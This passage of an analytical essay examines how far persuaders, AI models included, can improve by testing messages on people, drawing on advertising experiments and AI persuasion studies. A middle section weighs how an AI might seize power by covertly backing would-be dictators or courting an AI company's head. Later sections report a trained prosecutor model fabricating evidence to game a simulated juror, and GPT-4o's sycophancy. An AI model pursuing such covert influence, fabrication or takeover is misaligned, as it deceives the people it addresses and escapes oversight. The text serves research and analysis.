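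Measuring sales directly avoids these errors, but sales vary so much between customers that an advert's effect is hard to detect. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyses 25 experiments with American retailers and financial firms. Most of the experiments reached millions of people. An earlier version, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Over two weeks the average customer spends $7, but most buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. If half of each sale is gross profit, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return.

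When the outcome is an amount of money, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/d)²

This is the formula for clicks with σ², the variance of sales, in place of p(1−p). The number grows with the square of the noise (σ) divided by the effect (d). For the typical retailer it gives:

| What the retailer wants to find out | Difference in sales per person | People per group |
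|---|---|---|
| Whether a campaign with a 25% return has any effect | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| Whether the return is 50% or zero | $0.14 | 4.5 million |
| Whether the return is 10% or zero | $0.028 | 112.5 million |

To tell a 50% return from zero, the retailer has to follow 9 million people for two weeks, or 18 million person-weeks. Lewis and Rao say that an informative experiment typically needs more than 10 million person-weeks. Only three of their 25 experiments were large enough to reliably tell a 50% return from zero. Telling a 10% return from zero would take 225 million people, about two-thirds of the population of the United States.

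Like a political campaign, a retailer that only wants the better of two advertisements can choose the apparent winner without being sure it is better. But sales data are so noisy that if the advertisements' effects differ by 2.8 cents in sales per person, a test with a million people per advertisement will pick the better one only about 60% of the time.

A very powerful persuader would have much less trouble with noise. If an advertisement raised sales by $3.50 per person instead of 35 cents, a test would need only 7,200 people per group to detect it. Noise mostly hides small improvements, but those are what testing usually produces. Noise is also worst for large companies whose customers already buy for many other reasons, and Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Hopkins's mail-order client had an easier task because he could trace each reply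 to a particular coupon.

### When two advertisements reach different people

Advertising platforms such as Google's choose different viewers for each advertisement, which researchers call divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, illustrate it with an imaginary landscaper in Houston who wants to know whether to promote beautiful gardens or gardens that save water. The platform randomly splits people into two groups, one for each advertisement, but its software then shows each advertisement to the people in its group who are most likely to respond to it. The water-saving advertisement may go mainly to people who care about nature, and the other mainly to people who like crafts and decoration.

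A test can favor the worse advertisement if the two are shown to different mixes of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landscaper tests one advertisement showing a beautiful garden and another showing a water-saving garden. Nature lovers click on the first 6% of the time and the second 5%, while craft lovers click 2% and 1% of the time. If nature lovers make up 40% of the first advertisement's viewers and 80% of the second's, the overall click rates are 3.6% and 4.2%. The landscaper then picks the water-saving garden, even though the beautiful garden does better with both groups.

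Braun and Schwartz tested job advertisements for the City of Detroit on Facebook and Instagram in 2018 and found that different advertisements reached different mixes of people. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements featuring a domestic violence officer, but 47.4% of those who saw advertisements featuring a patrol officer. The researchers could see this difference because Facebook reports viewers' gender. They could not correct for other differences because Facebook doesn't report most of the information its software uses to choose viewers. With a comparison group that sees no advertisement, researchers can measure how much each advertisement affected its own viewers, but the two sets of viewers still differ.

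Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook. They compared the viewers of different versions on characteristics such as age, number of friends and the numerical profile that Meta uses to choose advertisements. The groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations in 22% of these comparisons, but in only 0.16% of the comparisons from 3,204 tests of an advertisement against no advertisement.

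Advertisers caused some of the imbalance by choosing different budgets or audiences for the two versions. The imbalance was smaller when the settings matched, especially if the advertiser asked Meta to reach as many people as possible rather than those most likely to buy. Burtch and colleagues found no clear imbalance with the strictest settings, but only 20 of the advertisers' tests used those settings, even after the researchers searched two more years of records.

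Most of the researchers work for Meta, and they say the company intends divergent delivery because it lets advertisers see how each version will perform in ordinary use. That is a good defence if the advertiser will keep using Meta. But no software chooses the listeners for a speech or a private conversation, so the winning message may do worse there than the one it beat. A chatbot company can avoid the problem by assigning its own users to versions at random.

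### From opinions to actions

Even a properly randomised test can mislead a persuader who needs people to act if it measures only their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both opinions and actions among 14,779 British adults. The researchers collected 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026.

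The researchers paid participants to chat with an AI model for an average of about seven minutes each. In the main groups, the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, the voting system or the treatment of pigs. A comparison group discussed something neutral, such as recycling. Before and after the chat, the researchers asked participants how much they supported the petition. They counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and submitted the form.

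The chats raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

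The experiments found no evidence that the effects go together, but these correlations can't rule out a fairly strong link. With only eight strategies, the result is compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.8, and with 15 combinations, it is compatible with one of about 0.5. Each strategy's effect is also an estimate from about 1,000 people, and errors in the estimates push the correlation towards zero.

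The results for one strategy, giving people facts and evidence about the issue, are more convincing. In the first experiment, models instructed to do this raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but had about the same effect on signing. In the second, the strategy was again among the best for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight for signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7. A campaigner who chose facts and evidence because they did well in an opinion survey would therefore have collected about 75 fewer signatures per 1,000 conversations than with the best strategy.

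Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because the two effects involve different people. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The AI got them to do something they already approved of, much as Hopkins sold Quaker Oats to people who already ate oatmeal. For the group opposing the dam, messages that win over doubters would score best in an opinion survey, but the group may need messages that get its sympathisers to act.

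The study also suggests that a persuader can do quite well without finding the best strategy. Every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points, even though nobody had first trained the models on thousands of attempts to collect signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants were paid to talk to the AI, think the harder problem may be getting people to talk to it at all.

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and the chats had less impressive effects on actions that required more. In the first experiment, people could give part of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and the chats raised the average gift by 8 pence. People could also earn money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. The chats added an average of 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers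 left out a petition on child poverty. Nobody in either experiment had to give up an evening a week or risk a job, so the results are poor evidence about that kind of commitment.

### Approval and what comes after it

Something that people like in a test may still turn out badly when it reaches everyone, as OpenAI learned in April 2025 after it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. In training, OpenAI rewards replies that score well on several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

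Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, which of two replies they preferred, and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new model, and the automated evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test results and released the model.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The new model had been flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Unlike Hopkins's client, OpenAI had trusted a test over personal judgement, and the people who vaguely felt that something was wrong turned out to be right.

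OpenAI has offered two explanations that point to different remedies. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, it needed a longer test. In a later, fuller account, OpenAI said that the A/B test lacked the right measures and that no evaluation before the release tested specifically for flattery. In that case, a short test might have been enough if somebody had known what to look for. The timing favours the second explanation, since OpenAI saw the problem within two days of the full release.

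The episode is only partly about influence. A model that urges people to act on impulse may influence them a good deal, and they may enjoy it. But a persuader who wants somebody's loyalty for years needs to know whether flattery eventually becomes tiresome or makes the person more dependent. A thumbs-up counts the same in either case, and neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures on what happened to users' trust.

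Counting sales for longer captures more of an advertisement's effect, but it also adds noise. Lewis and colleagues explain that advertisers usually stop counting one to four weeks after a campaign, because the effect fades while customers' spending keeps varying. Suppose the typical retailer's campaign adds 35 cents per person in its two weeks and another 15 cents over the next six. If purchases in different weeks are unrelated, the standard deviation of spending per person rises from $75 over two weeks to $150 over eight. The total effect is larger, at 50 cents, but the retailer needs 1.4 million people per group to detect it instead of 720,000.

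Opinions are easier to track than spending, and researchers have surveyed people again a month after an AI persuaded them. But a persuader who waits a month for each result gets only twelve rounds of learning a year. Even a survey a month later doesn't measure what people will do for a cause when it requires sacrifice.

### Few attempts, and targets that change

Some kinds of influence give a persuader few chances to learn. There may be only five officials who can approve a project, and a movement usually has one leader at a time. Suppose one way of approaching officials works 30% of the time and another works 50%. That difference would be enormous in advertising, but a tester would need to try each one on about 94 officials to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

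With five officials each way, and a coin toss to settle ties, the tester would pick the better approach about 74% of the time. So a tester can learn something from ten attempts when the difference is large. But this assumes that the officials are interchangeable and don't talk to each other. A reader who ignores a newsletter invitation doesn't warn the next reader, whereas an official who suspects manipulation may tell colleagues, call the police or change the rules. By the tenth attempt, the persuader faces more suspicious people than at the first. Denver's con men had this problem, because the repetition that let them perfect their swindle also let Van Cise see it often enough to recognise the script.

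An alliance adds another difficulty because its members react to each other. If ten members decide independently, and each is 95% likely to stay for a year, there is a 60% chance that all of them will. Raising each member's chance to 99% makes it 90%, so a persuader who got slightly better at handling individuals could make the whole alliance much safer. But real allies watch for signs that others are about to leave, and a test on separate individuals can't measure how quickly one departure would cause the rest.

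An AI could partly overcome this by practising when little is at stake. If an official uses it every day as an assistant, it sees how she responds to thousands of small suggestions before it makes an important one. The inside man got similar feedback by living alongside one mark for two weeks, but the AI would get it for much longer. It would learn which arguments she listens to and when she is tired, but less about how she behaves when her career is at risk, since that seldom comes up.

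### Historical leaders and human proxies

People who worry about AI takeovers have argued about whether history settles the matter. Sceptics say power works roughly like an efficient market, in which somebody has already taken the easy opportunities and rivals quickly close any new ones. People push back against manipulation, or even against strange events they can't explain, whereas software stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it.

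The other side points to Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler, and argues that if humans could take over a country, a much more capable AI should be able to as well. It could do so without holding office, by helping many ambitious people at once, dropping those who get nowhere and putting more effort behind those who make progress. If the times were unfavourable, it could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did.

The sceptics' comparison with markets is useful but limited. An efficient market makes it hard to profit from what everybody already knows, but someone with a new ability can still profit until others catch up. Revolutions are common enough to show that rivals don't block every opportunity. Much depends on whether the new ability is shared. If every politician has an equally persuasive AI, their advantages may largely cancel out, but they won't if one company's model is far ahead.

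How well a society resists manipulation also depends on whether it has heard of earlier attempts. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) discusses three expeditions in which small groups of Europeans took large territories or vital ports in the early sixteenth century. Cortés took the Aztec ruler hostage. About a decade later, the same method worked for Pizarro against the ruler of the Incas, because the news had not travelled and the Incas seem to have known nothing of the earlier case. These are imperfect examples of persuasion, since the invaders also had better weapons and brought diseases, though Cortés's army was mostly local allies. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, warns that the cases don't prove anything about AI. A modern government would probably hear within hours if somebody had tried the same thing in a neighbouring country.

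The dictators wanted power unusually badly, which is one reason to think they owed their success to more than luck. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years beforehand. Few people have such ambitions, but nearly all dictators did, so ambition must have helped.

Ambition may have helped dictators a great deal and still left their odds of taking power very poor. Suppose one in 10,000 adults in a country of 50 million is that ambitious, and one of those 5,000 people becomes dictator in a generation. Every dictator is then ambitious, but an ambitious person's chance of becoming dictator is only one in 5,000. The other 4,999 mostly don't appear in history books. An AI that backed 100 of the 5,000 at random, and gave them no useful help, would have about a 2% chance of backing the future dictator.

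If the AI's help raised each person's chance of success to 1%, and their fates were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. So the argument depends mostly on how much the help improves each person's chance, and past dictators can't settle that because none of them had such a backer. The people the AI helped also wouldn't have independent fates, because they would be competing for the same office, and if the police discovered who was behind one of them, the police would start looking for the others.

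A backer waiting for a crisis might also drop people too early, since some who get nowhere beforehand could succeed once it comes. At the start of 1917 Lenin was an exile in Switzerland with few obvious prospects, and by the end of the year he was running Russia. Hitler spent much of 1924 in prison after a failed coup. A backer who kept only those making steady progress might well have abandoned both. Early progress is a proxy, like a click, and no backer can watch enough revolutions to learn how well it predicts the result. An AI could instead keep supporting everybody, but this would cost more and take longer, and its developer might replace it before the crisis came.

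Some sceptics add that even dictators never had complete control, because they had to work within an economy and a political system full of people with their own aims. The usual reply is that an AI wouldn't need complete control. Stalin had enough to get an atomic bomb built, and an AI that wanted factories or computers might need no more than that. This reply seems right but incomplete, because Stalin held that control himself, while an AI that worked through a dictator would also have to control the dictator.

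The conservatives who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to manage him, but within months he had pushed most of them aside. A backer can't test beforehand whether someone will stay loyal once he no longer needs help, because while he needs it he has every reason to appear grateful. An AI that backed someone might keep its influence over him by remaining useful, or by watching him more closely than a human could. It would still be relying on a prediction about how he would behave in a position he had never held.

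The AI could take a shorter route than revolution by winning over the head of an AI company, which might give it access to hundreds of millions of users. Very few people hold such jobs, so the AI would have little chance to practise on them. But it might already be talking to them and their staff every day, and they may be more inclined than most people to trust something they helped to build.

Whether practice on ordinary people would prepare an AI for such attempts depends on what it learned from them. Reagan's skill carried over from factories to national television, but Hopkins's free offers, which had worked for food, failed for toothpaste. Ways of listening, reassuring people and answering objections probably transfer better than knowledge of which message will work. An AI that had talked privately with ten thousand town councillors would probably be good at calming a nervous minister,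 but would know much less about what the cabinet would do once two ministers had discussed what it told them.

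## How much AI systems gain from practising on people

Researchers can measure the effect of practice on an AI better than anyone could for Hopkins or Reagan, because they can test the same model with and without it. They can also compare a model never trained to persuade with people who have practised for years.

### Expert persuaders against general-purpose models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models, such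 as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

The human persuaders had very different amounts of experience.

| Persuaders | Preparation and practice | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 conversations each in their careers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
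| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid preparation and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation, 25 conversations and a coaching tool | 9.7 |

The AI models beat all of these groups. They beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points before coaching, although every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four were world champions. The debaters had also chosen the policies that everyone argued about.

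In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Why practice did so little for the experts

The groups with more preparation did somewhat better, but the preparation may not be the reason. The tournament performers were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 entrants, so they may have been good at persuading people from the start. The canvassers had talked to far more people than anyone else but did no better than the tournament group. Much of what they knew about raising money may have been useless in a typed argument about policy.

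Nearly all of this practice also lacked a measurement of persuasion. The debaters could read their partners' replies, but they didn't find out how far they had moved anyone's opinion. The tournament entrants learned only whether they had reached the next round.

Over two four-hour sessions, the coaching tool showed the debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own transcripts. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But in a direct comparison they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 0.5-point loss to a 2.5-point gain.

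Each debater had only about 20 measured conversations to learn from, which is very few when the results are noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points across conversations, and that one style of arguing is on average 3 points better than another. A debater who used each style ten times would see the better one come out ahead only 63% of the time. With a thousand conversations in each style, it would almost always come out ahead.

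Practice also couldn't make the debaters write as fast as the AI. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of humans and versions of the AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the slowed AI differed in speed, length and number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

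Most of the AI's lead therefore seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly, which requires no practice on people. The tie also counts against the AI less than it might appear to, because the AI had never been trained on the task and, even without its speed advantage, matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had prepared for weeks.

### The trials the models inherited

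This is good evidence that general intelligence and the written record are enough, but the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human argument, and their developers had also trained them on people's ratings of their replies. These ratings don't measure persuasion, but a model can learn from them which explanations people find clear and pleasant, and that knowledge is useful for persuading people.

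The instruction to argue from facts and evidence also came from trials. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, with one of eight instructions assigned at random. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies with respectable research behind them did worse than the instruction just to be persuasive, such as tying the argument to the listener's moral values or drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing. Somebody who had only read the research could easily have chosen one of these.

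If the instruction added the same 2.3 points in the later experiments, an AI without it would still have beaten the elite debaters, but by about half as much. This estimate is rough because the later experiments used different models. The strategy for raising donations, explaining concretely what a gift would achieve, also came from the earlier experiments on petitions.

These trials required tens of thousands of people, but their main result can be written in one sentence that anyone can add to a prompt. The scammers' playbooks helped the AI in the romance-baiting trial in the same way.

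### A reward model for persuasion

The *Levers* study also measured the effect of giving a model its own practice. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o, called the reward model, on 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone and the person's change of opinion was known. The reward model learned to predict how persuasive a possible next reply would be, given the conversation so far.

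When a persuading model then talked to somebody new, it wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The persuading model stayed the same throughout, so only the reward model had learned from practice.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of training open models, which anyone can download and modify, to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier dialogues. The table compares both methods with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

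| Change | Effect without it (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Copying successful dialogues, with open models | 7.3 | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in training (a prediction) | 10.6 | 1.6 |

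The reward model raised the effect of open models by nearly a third. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among open models given the same later training, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 points. At that rate, adding the reward model had the same effect as increasing computing nearly 20-fold.

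Commercial models gained much less. In one experiment the reward model made no difference to them, and in another it added 0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variation to choose from. Suppose the reward model picks from 12 replies whose persuasive effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects. The reply it picks will on average be 0.49 points more persuasive than a typical one. If the standard deviation is 0.25 points, the gain is only 0.12.

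The researchers think a reward model could do better than theirs did. All the replies it compared at a given turn followed the same instruction, so it could choose the best story but couldn't switch from stories to statistics. They also collected conversations and trained the model only once. A company could collect new conversations using the chosen replies, retrain the reward model on them and repeat, but the study doesn't show how quickly the gains would run out.

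The 56,283 conversations would fill the careers of five or six canvassers. At the study's average of nine minutes each, they total about 8,400 hours, which would cost about £100,000 at £12 an hour. This is cheap for a large company, and cheaper still if it already has the users, although it would have to find a way to measure their opinions.

### Why copying successes may not work

A dialogue can rank among the 9,000 most persuasive because the person was easy to persuade. A model trained to copy that dialogue learns what the persuader said, whether or not it helped. The reward model was also trained on conversations that failed, so it could learn how they differed from the rest. People who learn influence from the memoirs of successful people have the same problem as the first model, because they don't see the failures.

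A later experiment, reported in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, some of them written by a small model that the researchers had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Further training on persuasive arguments increased the model's effect by 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers then trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. This last stage, the only one that used measured differences between arguments, added just 0.03.

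The two results may be compatible. Conspiracy websites are poor material for learning to argue, so the first gain may have come from undoing the harm from training on them. With about 170 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a gain of 0.2 from the last stage. Texts by GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which also suggests that the experiment wasn't very sensitive.

The biggest gain from training in the *Levers* study came from OpenAI's changes to the later stages of GPT-4o's training, rather than from the reward model or the copying. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. If the changes relied on users' ratings, GPT-4o had been practising on people, but to please them rather than to persuade them.

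### What the training leaves out

The reward model learned to predict how people's opinions would change by the end of a conversation, so nothing in its training favoured changes that last. A month after people talked to GPT-4o without the reward model, 36–42% of the original effect remained. In the experiments with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that after five to ten months the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations. None of these follow-ups tested the reward model's choices, so its extra 2.32 points might fade faster or slower than the rest.

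The training also did not reward telling the truth. With the reward model, the share of open models' claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points. The instruction to use facts reduced accuracy more. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with a different one.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. But in the experiments with experts, people were hardly more likely to feel their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A model that learns only from its listeners' reactions therefore gets little feedback when it starts making false claims.

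### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has tried the same idea on a commercial scale. Its advertising system offers to rewrite an advertiser's text, and the advertiser can choose up to five versions to run. The model behind this feature first learned to imitate a set of well-written examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on how well ads performed.

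Advertisers had long been testing several texts for the same advertisement, so the practice data already existed. Meta collected pairs of ads that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to score the text with the higher click rate above the other. A model trained to predict each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

AdLlama then learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever scores well. The score for each attempt was:

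score = r − β × drift − α × length

Here r is the reward model's rating of the text, drift measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the starting model, and β and α set the size of the two penalties. Without the length penalty, the model tended to write advertisements that were too long. The drift penalty keeps it near the kind of text that the reward model has learned to judge. Errors in the reward model are a serious problem, because training will push the model toward any kind of text that the reward model overrates.

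Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers, giving half of them the new model and the rest the imitator. The click rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitator, a relative increase of 6.7%. The result is barely statistically significant, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8. Since Meta's software favours the versions that do best, some of the increase may have come from having more versions to choose from.

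Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Meta, acknowledge that they used clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily, and that they trained AdLlama only once, on old records of other people's trials, and never on the results of its own advertisements. Even so, it achieved a gain that most teams at Bing or Airbnb would have been very pleased with.

Records of trials can matter even more when the task is narrow. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used the Upworthy headline tests to check whether a model could tell which of two headlines had drawn more clicks. Without training on test results, a small model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After training on the results of earlier tests, it was right 86.5% of the time on later ones. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time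 without that training.

Part of the reason is that the untrained small model tended to choose headlines that asked a question, which got fewer clicks. Jung and An kept only pairs with a clear winner, so the figures would be lower for a typical test. The training also helped less in other settings. On a news site, it did no better than asking a model that was given the reader's past clicks, and for predicting how long people would watch a video, no text-only method did much better than chance.

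General ability seems to help more in a conversation, where a persuader can find relevant facts and answer objections, than in choosing a headline for one website's readers. Choosing a headline depends on those readers' tastes, which may be recorded only in test results.

### Practising on a simulated juror

A developer who doesn't want to pay people to take part can train one model to persuade another that stands in for a human listener. This is riskier than using a simulated listener to forecast how people will respond. A random error in a forecast does limited harm, but training pushes the persuader to exploit the ways the simulated listener responds differently from a real person.

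Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, had divided the trial records into separate pieces of evidence, so it is possible to check whether a prosecutor is inventing things.

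In each game, the prosecutor made three arguments to a larger model playing a juror. After each one, the juror reported how likely it was to convict, from 0 to 1. A stubborn juror started at 0.1. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's estimate by the end of the game, plus a small bonus for answering in the right format. Reinforcement learning made the prosecutor more likely to repeat whatever had produced the largest rises.

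Before training, the smallest prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's belief by 0.49 on average. After 100 steps of training, the average rise was 0.86, nearly the maximum of 0.9 for a juror who starts at 0.1. The prosecutor also went from making up about one claim per game to making up more than six. It made up more claims in two situations it hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

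The trained prosecutor also began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which would sound strange to a human juror. The simulated juror had to report its belief as a number after every argument, and developers train language models to follow instructions. Asking for a higher number may therefore work on a model for reasons unrelated to how people make up their minds. There was also no defence lawyer to object to the invented evidence.

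Some of the tricks might still work on people. Listeners in the experiments with experts could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a real juror might well believe a made-up witness if nobody contradicted the prosecutor. The game's results don't distinguish tricks that exploit gullibility in general from tricks that exploit this model. The model that played the juror also counted the fabrications, so the counts may contain errors.

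When Wei and colleagues deducted points for dishonest or coercive tactics, the smallest prosecutor model used fewer than half as many of them. But its ability to move the juror grew by only 27%, compared with about 75% when it was scored only on the juror's belief. Describing the forbidden tactics in the instructions had less effect. The model used fewer of them at first but returned to them as training went on, even when its written reasoning identified them as forbidden.

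### Whether simulated practice works on people

Simulated listeners and people respond to different things. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models judged which replies would change the poster's mind. Their judgements agreed only slightly with the posters' own, with a kappa between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement.

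The strongest influences were the same for the models and people. Both were more persuaded by replies that were longer or linked to a source. But people responded better to replies that introduced something new, while the models responded better to replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotion and too much to the writer's credentials.

Simulated people are also often too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes customer-service tasks in which AI agents succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who were polite and volunteered everything the agent needed, but only 63.6% of the time with real ones. For *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message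 in a conversation with an AI. About half barely changed their opinion, and the others changed it early and then partly changed back. An ordinary language model playing the listener didn't reproduce these patterns, and it changed its opinion too readily even when the persuader was crude. Which AI looked most persuasive also depended on which simulated listener the researchers used.

An obvious precaution is to test the trained persuader on a different simulated listener. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a persuader that passed this kind of test. Cheng and colleagues found that training against varied listeners, rather than one kind, increased small models' effect by 2.5–12%, even when the listener was a model they hadn't trained against. But the models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed with one another considerably more than with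 people, so a trick that works on one model may work on most of them and still fail on a person.

Even so, in one test, practice on simulated customers made a model's sales pitches more appealing to real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained a small model to write pitches for simulated customers with different personalities. These customers preferred the trained model's pitches to the original model's about 56% of the time. Real people, asked which of two pitches would make them more likely to buy, preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (also 56%). The improvement carried over almost completely, at least to what people said they would do. The share of pitches containing misleading claims also rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.6%.

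This result may differ from the courtroom one because the models were trained to different degrees. El and Zou trained their model lightly and gained six points. A model can probably gain that much from changes that persuade both people and machines, such as explaining more clearly what a product does. Wei and colleagues trained until the juror was almost certain, and by then the prosecutor had presumably run out of easy improvements and was relying more on the juror's quirks. If so, simulated practice would be useful at first but increasingly misleading as training continued.

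A developer could look for that point by periodically testing the model on people. Large gains take fewer comparisons to detect than small ones. About 500 comparisons are enough to detect a six-point advantage four times out of five, but detecting a one-point advantage equally often would take nearly 20,000.

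## Whether anyone notices the experiments

An AI that practised on people would run the same risk as Denver's con men, since every repetition gives somebody another chance to recognise the script. The size of the risk depends on who has to notice. An experiment may be obvious to the people in it, to the company that hosts it, or to the public and the authorities, and still go unnoticed by the others.

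The people in an experiment have the least evidence that it is happening. A reader who sees version B of a newsletter invitation never sees version A, so she has nothing to compare it with. If the wording seems pushy, she will probably attribute that to the site's editor. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. Chatbot users are in a similar position. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that a chatbot could secretly influence what people buy. Many of their participants said that the AI had affected their decisions, though people are poor judges of what has influenced them.

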